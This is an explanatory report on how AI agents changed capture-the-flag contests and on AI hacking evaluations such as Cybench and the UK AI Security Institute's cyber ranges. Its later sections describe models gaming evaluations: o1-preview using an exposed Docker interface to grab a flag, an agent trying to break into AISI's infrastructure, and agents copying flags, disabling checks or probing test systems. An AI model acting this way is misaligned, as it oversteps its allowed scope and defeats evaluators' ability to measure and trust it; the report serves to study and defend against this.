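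According to dax, the response was very positive. Players in the No-AI contest no longer felt they had to use agents to keep up, which made the game more enjoyable. Some complained that the rules were too long, or that it wasn't clear what counted as giving part of a puzzle to an AI tool. Others hadn't realised that the rules covered only the No-AI contest. The organisers plan to keep the rules but shorten and clarify them. These opinions come from a survey of contestants, so they don't include anyone who had stopped taking part.

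Players on the AI side disagreed about "AI traps", parts of a puzzle meant to mislead an agent. Two groups of puzzles had them. Some teams wanted more, to push their agents to the limit, while others found even these annoying. dax decided against writing separate puzzles for the AI contest because that would need either twice as many volunteers or more use of AI to write them, and he expected the quality to suffer.

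HFCTF's organisers also experimented with the scoring, partly because agents do so well at the standard jeopardy game. They added King of the Hill puzzles and bonuses for the first team to solve a puzzle. Most players preferred the old format. King of the Hill occupied one member of each team for the whole event, and because there were so many puzzles, the bonuses often went to whichever team happened to open a puzzle first.

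### Enforcing a ban

Because HFCTF split its scoreboard, its organisers became what dax calls the "AI police". They seldom had to investigate anyone, and when they did they could walk over to the team's table, but some volunteers were uncomfortable questioning a team that might be cheating. EPFL (2026), a Swiss university, likewise banned language models from the final of its LakeCTF, where ten teams played in person.

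Organisers of online competitions can't see their players, and they have tried both strict and relaxed rules on language models, as an organiser explains in *ritsec 2026*. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of language models and listed those teams on a separate scoreboard. It offered no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. RITSEC's 2026 game banned any use of language models to solve puzzles and enforced the ban strictly.

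Policing can take a lot of work. At BYUCTF, an online game from Brigham Young University, the organisers disqualified so many teams in 2026 that they could not publish a scoreboard until days after the game ended. They banned 65 teams before they had a top ten they could trust, according to one organiser's account, *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* (2026). They had disqualified very few in 2025, though the same organiser admits they may not have been looking. Cheating in a CTF can also mean sharing flags, so the 65 bans were not necessarily all for AI use.

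Some organisers try to make puzzles that AI systems can't solve. *CTFs and AI* lists many of these measures, including fake flags, false leads, instructions on video, and hidden text that tells the AI to stop. It notes that some work for only a couple of months and that false leads don't affect every team. These measures might catch a careless player with an ordinary agent but are unlikely to stop a strong team that checks what its agent is doing.

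A ban therefore seems practical in a room with a few dozen teams, but much less so online. Removing prizes, as KalmarCTF did, lowers the incentive to cheat, but many people still care about their ranking. Kearns and colleagues expect serious comparisons between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where players can see how others work.

### Has AI ended the CTF as a test of skill?

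In May 2026 a former member of some of the world's strongest teams published *The CTF scene is dead*. The author, who had won DownUnderCTF, Australia's largest CTF, several times, argues that open competitions have stopped working because "the scoreboard does not measure human skill cleanly anymore". The tie among picoCTF's top 50 supports this view.

The security company OtterSec blames the jeopardy format. A puzzle is either solved or not, so once AI can solve nearly all of them, every good team ends up close to the maximum score. OtterSec says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the small differences that remain are largely luck, or depend on which team can pay for more AI use. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* gives a similar account of a 2026 BSides contest, where the company's staff saw the winning strategy shift towards automated systems that send easy puzzles to a quick,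 light model and difficult ones to a more powerful one.

Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that human contests are becoming the benchmark for the AI era. The best human team's win at NeuroGrid supports this view, as does the number of people who chose to play without AI at HFCTF. However, the company's own figures also give the critics some support. Fifteen teams completed every puzzle at its 2026 event, so the score could not show which of them was best.

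The two sides are partly talking about different contests. The critics' case is strong for open online jeopardy games, where nobody can check who or what solved a puzzle, but much weaker for a supervised final like LakeCTF's. CTF scores were never a very clean measure of individual skill, because teams shared the work, students passed flags around, and anyone with better tools had an advantage. AI has made help easier to get and far more capable, so a beginner can now get a score that used to require years of practice.

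OtterSec sees attack-defense and King of the Hill games as a step in the right direction, because teams compete directly and there is no maximum score to reach. These formats would probably spread out the teams' scores again, but they wouldn't distinguish the players' skill from their agents'. The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was an attack-defense game played entirely by machines. If every team brings an agent, the team with the best one may win. The HFCTF survey also suggests that many players would miss the old format.

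Other organisers have made skill with AI part of the test, as the 2026 iCTF did with its "agentic challenges". In South Korea, a government-run contest started with 260 teams and sent 40 to the final, according to a December report, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026). Finalists had to design and build their own AI agents to solve security problems. A good result there is evidence that a team can build a useful agent, but it doesn't show whether its members could have solved the problems themselves.

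## Testing AI models with CTF tasks and cyber ranges: Cybench and the UK AI Security Institute

Evaluators can test an AI model without running a competition. They can give an agent puzzles from past CTFs, let it work on them without human help, and have a computer count the flags it finds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose automatic tests of this kind early on. Ghanem (2025) explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute often has only a short time with a new model before release. AISI adapted public puzzles and paid for new ones.

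The best-known public set of CTF tasks for testing AI models is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). It contains 40 jeopardy-style puzzles, dating from 2022 to 2024, from four competitions: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploiting programs and miscellaneous skills.

### One puzzle as an automatic test

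Zhang and colleagues use as their example a puzzle called MOTP, a website that asks for one-time passwords as well as an ordinary login. Its files contain a working username and password, and a mistake in the code lets an attacker bypass the one-time passwords.

AISI publishes a framework called Inspect for running tests on models. Cybench is one of the tests available for it, and Inspect Evals' *Cybench* documents the set-up. A task like MOTP runs as follows:

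1. Inspect starts two containers on a shared network. One contains Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and the agent's commands run there. The other runs the vulnerable website.
2. The agent receives a short description of the goal and a copy of the website's files. The copy contains a dummy flag. The real flag is in the website's container.
3. The model itself runs outside both containers. It writes a command, Inspect runs the command in the Kali container, and the model reads the output before writing the next one.
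4. When the agent submits a string, a scoring program outside the containers compares it with the stored answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

In the original version, the agent also got the point if the real flag appeared in the output of one of its commands. It had at most 15 turns. In March 2026, the maintainers removed MOTP from Inspect's version over a software licence, leaving the other 39 tasks.

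In an ordinary CTF, the players bring their own computers. In these tests, the evaluators also host the attacker's machine, so they have to confine it as well as the target. This is difficult because the agent needs hacking tools and may install more. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the agent's Kali container has unrestricted network access, and evaluators must explicitly accept the risk before the test starts. With Kubernetes, they can limit the agent to a list of approved internet domains. Inspect Evals' documentation describes Docker as the default in one place and Kubernetes as the default in another, so it is worth checking which one is in use.

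Evaluators also have to keep the answers out of models' training data. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* describes another set of 13 puzzles for Inspect, from Google DeepMind. The public code for these puzzles contains placeholders instead of the flags, and the real flags are in the container images. As at BSidesSF in 2017, keeping the flags secret then depends on keeping the images secure.

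Zhang and colleagues also broke puzzles into smaller questions, because a pass or fail doesn't show how close a failed agent came. MOTP has five questions, starting with which file contains the login details and ending with the flag. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o misidentified the file containing the flaw in the one-time passwords but answered the other four questions correctly. It scored 4 out of 5 on the questions and full marks for the flag.

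### Ranking puzzles by the first human solve

Most competitions give each puzzle points based on the organisers' guess at its difficulty. Cybench instead uses first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve the puzzle during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

This ranking predicted the agents' results well in 2024. Without the smaller questions, at least one agent solved 73% of the puzzles with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, and no agent solved a puzzle that had taken people longer.

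First solve time is still a rough measure of human effort. It is the time taken by the fastest of many teams, and several people on that team may have worked together. A puzzle that most teams left until later would also look harder than it was. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that times from different competitions are hard to compare.

New competitions may no longer provide this kind of human baseline. The fastest players in the 2026 picoCTF probably used AI, so a benchmark based on their first solve times would partly compare new models with older ones.

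### From attempts to a solve rate

A model's results can vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators usually repeat each task. The simplest solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed, often written pass@1. Other evaluators report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

Suppose that an agent tries four puzzles ten times each. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a puzzle, the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include a success is

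1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For a puzzle with one success in ten, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 84 of them miss the success. The chance of at least one success in three is therefore 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

| Puzzle | Successes in ten attempts | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
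| A | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 6 | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 42.5% | 57% | 75% |

The same 40 attempts can be scored as 42.5% or 75%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles when it had one attempt at each, and 17.5% when the best of three attempts counted.

Developers and AISI measure success on these puzzles differently. Google DeepMind counted a puzzle as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each puzzle in its own set and reports pass@12, while AISI reports the average for a single attempt. A higher score may therefore reflect a more generous measure rather than a better model.

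The more useful measure depends on the attack. Someone trying to exploit a downloaded program can fail nine times in private and lose only time and money, so pass@10 describes the danger fairly. The single-attempt rate matters more for an attack on a guarded network, where the attacker may get caught on the first failure.

### Cybench in 2026

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result in 2024, solving 7 of the 40 puzzles (17.5%) with one attempt at each. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100% on 35 of the puzzles, solving each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic's infrastructure could not run the other five. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

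Cybench still separates weak models from strong ones. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models, which scored between 17% and 27%. One of them, Meta's Code World Model, solved 25% of the puzzles when given ten attempts at each. The report takes these low scores as evidence of the limits of frontier models, but Anthropic's results had already overturned that conclusion.

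Some of the strong models' success could come from memory. Players publish their solutions after a competition, and recent models have had years of such text to learn from. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that were recent at the time, but they no longer are. The paper mentions an earlier study in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The newest models have done far too well on unpublished tests for memory to explain most of their ability, but a Cybench score alone can't rule out memory as the explanation.

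Even scoring by string comparison can go wrong. Anthropic found that its earlier scores had counted some correct submissions as failures. Faults in the tasks can also keep a perfect agent below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow the kind of takeover it asks for, so Epoch AI treats about 65% as the maximum score.

This makes it hard to interpret the scores on AISI's own expert-level puzzles. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Both models had plenty left to solve if the highest achievable score is near 100%, but little if it is close to their own scores. The gap of 2.8 percentage points between them is small either way.

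### What an isolated puzzle leaves out

Harder puzzles would delay the problem, but Ghanem thinks the usual CTF format leaves out much of what an attacker has to do. Most puzzles run on Linux servers, while company networks also contain Windows machines and other systems. The player usually only has to find a string, whereas an attacker might need to smuggle data out or disrupt equipment.

The network is also too simple. A typical puzzle has at most a few containers, all visible to one another, so an agent can quickly find every machine. It has few convincing false leads and rarely any monitoring for intruders. Real attackers spend much of their time mapping a network and abandoning routes that don't work. Ghanem says organisers leave this work out because it bores human players, but evaluators need to know whether an agent can do it.

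AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines that a player attacks in stages. What the player learns on one machine may be useful on another. Software can generate such networks automatically, but Ghanem thinks it is hard to generate a coherent story this way, in which, say, a document on one computer describes a system elsewhere. Existing ranges were mostly for training people, and often gave players an artificially narrow set of things to try.

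The ranges run on virtual machines rather than the containers that most CTF puzzles use. AISI considered adding firewalls to a Kubernetes cluster, but decided the cluster would still have trouble running Windows and realistic monitoring. Virtual machines on AISI's own physical servers solve these problems and let it run outdated, vulnerable software fairly safely.

One of AISI's first ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which the institute estimated would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. That is a score of 30% if only full completion counts, or 69% if each step counts. Epoch AI reports that the model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten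 attempts.

These ranges still fell short of what Ghanem had described. AISI says they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalise an agent for setting off alerts. They also contained planted flaws arranged in a sequence, like a chain of CTF puzzles.

### Zero Energy, the range with no planted route

AISI next built a range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

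AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. AISI says the models did so without human help and found routes that it had not intentionally built into the range.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives more detail from the institute's technical report. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with three separately administered Windows networks for corporate work, management, and research and development. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

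Each agent started on a Kali Linux virtual machine, connected to the network but with no login for it. Its goal was to gain control of the research network's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. The hash worked much like a flag. AISI gave the agents no hints about how to reach this goal.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
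| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 0 | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) says in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of this model from 10 to 13 November.

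Some reports compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with people.

AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen in its earlier ranges. An agent has less reason to do original research in a range with a planted route, so the test may partly explain the change. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

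### How far the result carries over to a real attack

Automatic security software was running while the models attacked Zero Energy, but no person or AI system was watching for alerts or responding to them. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a good security team to notice something and disconnect a machine. The test therefore can't show whether the models would go undetected, or what they would do if someone started removing their access.

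A mistake in the range's router also gave the models help that AISI hadn't intended. They could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the outside. AISI therefore treats the result as a test of an attacker who already has a foothold but no passwords. The result is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about the later stages of an attack, which Ghanem had identified in a talk as a weakness of CTF puzzles.

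Some other conditions made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside nested virtual machines, and the software lacked the updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services. But it had no real users and little old, forgotten equipment, and attackers often depend on both. A typical company's network would be larger and more confusing to navigate, though probably also more carelessly run.

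AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse some hacking requests. This makes sense for testing what a model is able to do, because safeguards may fail or an attacker may get hold of an unprotected copy. But the result doesn't measure what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users.

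Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing time, better supporting software or an expert guiding the agent could produce stronger attacks. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the result is a floor only for the network AISI ran, which had a faulty router and no defenders. The same models could do worse on a monitored network with a working router.

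GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that it was reliable on this network, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would win twelve times in a row only about once in 20 tries. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how it would do on others. Testing it on a second network with a different design would add more information than another twelve runs on Zero Energy.

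Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried GPT-6 Astra on a much wider range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This large increase supports AISI's finding that the newer model is much better. The results also show that a model that always beats one hardened network can still fail most tasks in a broader set.

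Some evidence also comes from real systems. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a cloud set-up to reach other people's data. The attack combined five separate steps and cost under £150 in tokens to find, and a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compares the skills involved to those its ranges test.

Criminals, however, may not need research as advanced as the models did on Zero Energy. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new. The Last Ones, which an AI system had already completed in April, is therefore probably a better model than Zero Energy of the danger to an organisation that has neglected basic security.

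### Why evaluators keep using these tests

Many of these objections don't undermine comparisons between models. All three models in the Zero Energy test faced a network with no defenders, so the lack of defenders can't explain why two of them always succeeded and the third always failed. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, but the difference between no successes and success in every completed run is still hard to dismiss.

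Developers and governments also have to decide before they have better evidence. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, reaching this threshold led the company to strengthen its safeguards, isolate the model more strictly during development and monitor everything it did. AISI's result supports OpenAI's rating. If evaluators had waited for proof from real attacks, the precautions would have come too late.

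Ghanem also gives a more practical reason. A range logs an agent's behaviour in detail, so evaluators can see where it gets stuck and defenders can learn what to look for. Information from real criminals would be better but is hard to get. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people are also valuable, though they need many participants. An automatic test can run hundreds of times while the institute still has access to the model.

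Anyone can run Cybench and check a developer's figures, but its solutions are on the internet. AISI can keep its ranges private, which avoids this problem but makes its results harder for others to repeat. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a set of more realistic ranges with common software for running different agents on them. The set was created partly because The Last Ones was not designed as an open benchmark.

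The tests also become too easy for models sooner than they used to. The best score on Cybench rose from 17.5% to 100% in less than two years. Two models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although the institute had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Success rates no longer distinguish those two models, so AISI can compare them only by time and cost, much as picoCTF had to rank its top 50 teams by when they finished. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for an attacker outside the network and one who already has a foothold.

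## Flags obtained without solving the task: OpenAI's o1 test and the US government's review of cheating

A correct flag in an automatic test proves that the agent obtained the string, but not how. Evaluators treat the total number of flags as a measure of hacking skill, which is valid only if the agents did the hacking that the tasks were meant to test.

An agent has three ways to get a flag without solving the task. It can look up a solution published after the original competition, use a flaw in the target that the puzzle's author never intended, or reach the back end, which holds the flags and the tools that control the targets.

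### A target that never started

An OpenAI model reached the back end in 2024, while the company was testing its o1 models on more than a hundred CTF puzzles. OpenAI (2024) describes the case in its September safety report for those models. In one attempt, a version called o1-preview had to break into a program running in a container elsewhere on the test network, but a bug in OpenAI's test system kept that container from starting.

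OpenAI ran its targets with Docker, which has a control interface for starting containers and reading their output. Only the evaluators should have been able to use this interface, but another mistake, in the network's configuration, exposed it to the model. The model found the interface while looking for the missing target, briefly tried to repair the target, and then used the interface to get the flag.

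OpenAI says its test system stayed secure because its security did not rely on the boundary between a container and the machine running it, or on the virtual machine's boundary. That is a sensible way to protect everything outside the test, but it doesn't protect the score, because the flag was inside those boundaries.

The 2017 BSidesSF game had also left a control interface within players' reach, but the player who reached it told the organisers. A scoring program that only compares strings would have given o1-preview the point. A check like kCTF's, which tests whether a puzzle is still solvable, could have stopped the attempt before the model began looking for another way in.

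OpenAI called what the model did benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. It also saw elements of "instrumental convergence" in the behaviour, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful means, such as wider access.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar case that happened later. AISI had accidentally set up a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. An impossible task seems to be a particularly bad fault, because a persistent agent can only try shortcuts.

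### What the US government found in its own tests

In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a review by Hamin and Edelman of cheating in tests CAISI had already run. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task actually works, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

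By this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention matters for a measurement and the model's does not. AISI's definition instead covers actions that are outside a task's scope or that its rules prohibit. It is more useful for judging whether a model follows instructions, while CAISI's is more useful for judging whether a score is meaningful.

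CAISI examined three benchmarks: Cybench; SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software; and a private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must attack a server by exploiting a particular known vulnerability.

There were too many transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, for people to read them all. AI models reviewed them first, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three different models received each transcript with the task's original score, the intended solution, a list of known ways to cheat, and examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

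| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Runs in which cheating produced a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at newer versions of the software, in which someone had already fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

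These are minimum figures, since the reviewers may have missed cases. The Cybench figure is also an average across models of very different ability. According to CAISI, it comes from four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the newest models in the review. The older models had none, which lowers the average.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag for at least one Cybench puzzle, but none guessed correctly. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents had found it.

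A larger test found far higher rates of cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran each of 22 models once on each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. With no instruction against cheating, the agents captured 210 flags in 506 runs. The agent cheated or tried to in 78 of those successful runs (37%). All but one of the models cheated at least once.

The 37% is a share of successful runs, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs. The 78 cheated successes make up 15% of all runs, still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues tested mostly newer models and gave them a web search tool. They also counted a success as cheated if the agent had searched for that puzzle's solution at any point, even if it found nothing useful, whereas CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating. The 37% therefore probably overstates the share of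 flags that depended on cheating, and CAISI's 0.3% is probably far too low for current models with web access.

AISI's results also suggest the behaviour is widespread. All five models it tested tried to cheat in some of their hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and neither did Kouremetis and colleagues.

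### How a few flags change a score

Take two of the models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When nothing in their instructions forbade cheating, each captured 19 of the 23 flags. Opus 4.8 had cheated in 11 of those successful runs and in 4 unsuccessful ones. GPT-5.5 had cheated in 4 successful runs and 1 unsuccessful one. Their scores depend heavily on what the evaluator does with those runs:

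| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count every flag | 19 of 23 (83%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Treat every run with cheating as a failure | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Leave out every run with cheating | 8 of 8 (100%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Run the test again with a rule against cheating, and count only clean successes | 20 of 23 (87%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

GPT-5.5's score falls from 83% to 65% when four flags it obtained without solving the task are excluded. Kouremetis and colleagues use the term "solve rate" only for the lower figure, and want evaluators to publish it alongside the share of all flags captured.

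The lower figure can be misleading too. Opus 4.8 gets only 35%, yet it solved 20 puzzles without cheating when its instructions included a simple rule, so it could evidently solve most of the puzzles whose answers it had searched for. Leaving out the runs with cheating is worse, because it gives Opus 4.8 a perfect score on eight puzzles, probably the ones it found easiest. Running the test again gives the best estimate of the three, though it doubles the work. The gap between 20 and 17 means little, since Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total can change by about four between runs.

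Kouremetis and colleagues also question Anthropic's near-perfect Cybench score for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not report checking the transcripts for cheating. When no rule forbade cheating in their test, Opus 4.6 captured 20 of the 23 flags, 5 of them in runs where it cheated. Under the strictest rule, it still solved 17 without cheating, with one attempt and 30 minutes for each. Anthropic was probably right that Cybench had become too easy for its best models, but the score alone was not enough to show it.

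### What human competitions allow

Looking things up is a normal part of playing CTF. The *Rules* for a competition run by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, allow "general internet research" but treat sharing flags or solutions as cheating. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes web search as a natural step in solving a puzzle, because players use it to read about techniques and similar flaws.

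The puzzles in a live competition are new, so a search can turn up a technique but rarely the answer. Two years later, the same search may return a walkthrough that includes the flag, so an evaluator who gives an agent the same puzzle under the original rules is running a different test.

Competitions have different rules on unintended flaws in a target. EverSec CTF lets players use them and asks for a report afterwards. GCU CSET's *Competition Rules* make exploiting unintended solutions a reason for immediate disqualification. In MITRE's eCTF, players have to describe how they captured each flag, and MITRE may take away the points if they don't.

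There is a strong case for allowing players to use such flaws, since much of hacking is finding weaknesses that nobody planted. OpenAI counted solutions that used them when it tested o1. Most of the models' solutions were shortcuts that the competitions' organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple trick for a puzzle meant to require an advanced one.

The back end is normally out of scope, though EverSec CTF makes an exception for puzzles that explicitly include its scoreboard or hosting platform.

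Competition organisers need to rank players fairly, while evaluators want to predict what a model could do elsewhere, so the same flag can deserve different treatment. On CVE-Bench, an agent that crashes a server by overwhelming it has not shown that it can exploit the specified vulnerability, although the crash might serve a real attacker just as well. AISI had planted no route in Zero Energy, so it counted every route the models found.

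Published solutions are harder to judge because real attackers look up known vulnerabilities, and an evaluator who bans all searching may underestimate what they can do. But no website lists the secrets stored on a particular company's server, so copying a flag from a walkthrough is almost no evidence of the ability to carry out a real attack.

Getting a flag from the back end may take more skill than solving the puzzle, and an evaluator should record it as a finding about the model. But it shouldn't count as a solved puzzle, because other models had no chance to exploit the same setup mistake if their targets and networks were working properly.

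### New puzzles and new flags

CAISI recommends that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes, state their rules clearly and agree on common conditions for each benchmark. Other researchers have tried replacing the puzzles or the flags.

Lee and colleagues at KAIST built a system that enters AI agents in live competitions, where the puzzles are new and have no published solutions. All the agents share one team account, and a program between them and the competition passes on only the first correct flag for each puzzle. Several agents can then attempt the same puzzle independently without adding teams to the scoreboard.

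In five competitions in 2025, three models solved an average of 6.3% of the puzzles, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of puzzles from 2017 to 2023. The models could have done better on the older set partly because they had memorised solutions, but the 2025 puzzles could also be harder, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, so old puzzles may still be good enough for a rough ranking.

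The main drawback of a live competition is that it ends, so evaluators can't repeat the test under the same conditions. Once players publish their solutions, the puzzles are no better protected than Cybench's. Evaluators can keep new puzzles private instead, as AISI does with its ranges, but writing them costs money.

It takes less work to keep the puzzle and generate a new flag for each run. If an agent copies a flag from an old walkthrough, that flag will be wrong, and the evaluator can recognise where it came from. The 2014 picoCTF used this method to catch students sharing flags. Burket, Chapman and colleagues report in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* that ten of the competition's puzzles had 100 versions each. Of 127,412 flags submitted for those puzzles, 1,081 were wrong for the team that sent them but right for another version.

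Generating versions automatically also created new faults. One puzzle asked players to decrypt a message, but in one of its 100 versions the random key was zero, which left the message readable. In another puzzle, a programming error made about one version in 13 reject the correct flag. The organisers had tested several versions beforehand and missed the error. Puzzles with live targets took more work, because the organisers had to set up each version by hand.

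New flags would stop a lot of simple copying. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the agent's records, they found 71 cheating attempts, 63 that copied a flag directly and 8 that used a walkthrough. New flags would have made the 63 copied flags invalid, but the agent could still have followed the walkthroughs. New flags also wouldn't have helped in the o1 test, because the exposed interface gave access to whatever flag was in use.

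### Limits on browsing, and rules against cheating

Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up solutions, but also removes legitimate help. In its hacking tests, CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and use a database of factored numbers for cryptography puzzles. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software packages and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

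Even the exception for software packages can leak answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent installed a package for NYU CTF Bench that gave it access to every flag in the benchmark. The restriction also has to withstand attack, as became clear in July 2026, when a search for benchmark answers led to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Different restrictions also make scores hard to compare. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without access.

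Writing rules for agents takes almost no effort. CAISI realised that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. Its rule for CVE-Bench was so broad that it seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

Kouremetis and colleagues measured the effect of rules by comparing no rule, a plain rule and a stern warning. In the warning, they listed the forbidden shortcuts and said that using any of them meant automatic failure.

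| | No rule | Plain rule | Stern warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the agent cheated or tried to | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Flags captured in runs with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Runs solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Rules clearly help, and on average the agents solved more puzzles properly when they had one. But eight models still captured flags in runs where they cheated after the stern warning. Runs in which agents searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which they probed the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed the system under the warning but had not done so without a rule. The numbers are small, but an evaluator who relies on a warning might see fewer searches and more attacks on the back end, which are worse.

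The sternest wording may also have led Opus 4.8 to solve fewer puzzles cleanly, an effect the averages hide. It solved 20 cleanly under the plain rule but only 14 under the warning, a larger drop than Kouremetis and colleagues would expect from chance. The model may have avoided some legitimate steps as a precaution.

### Reading the transcripts

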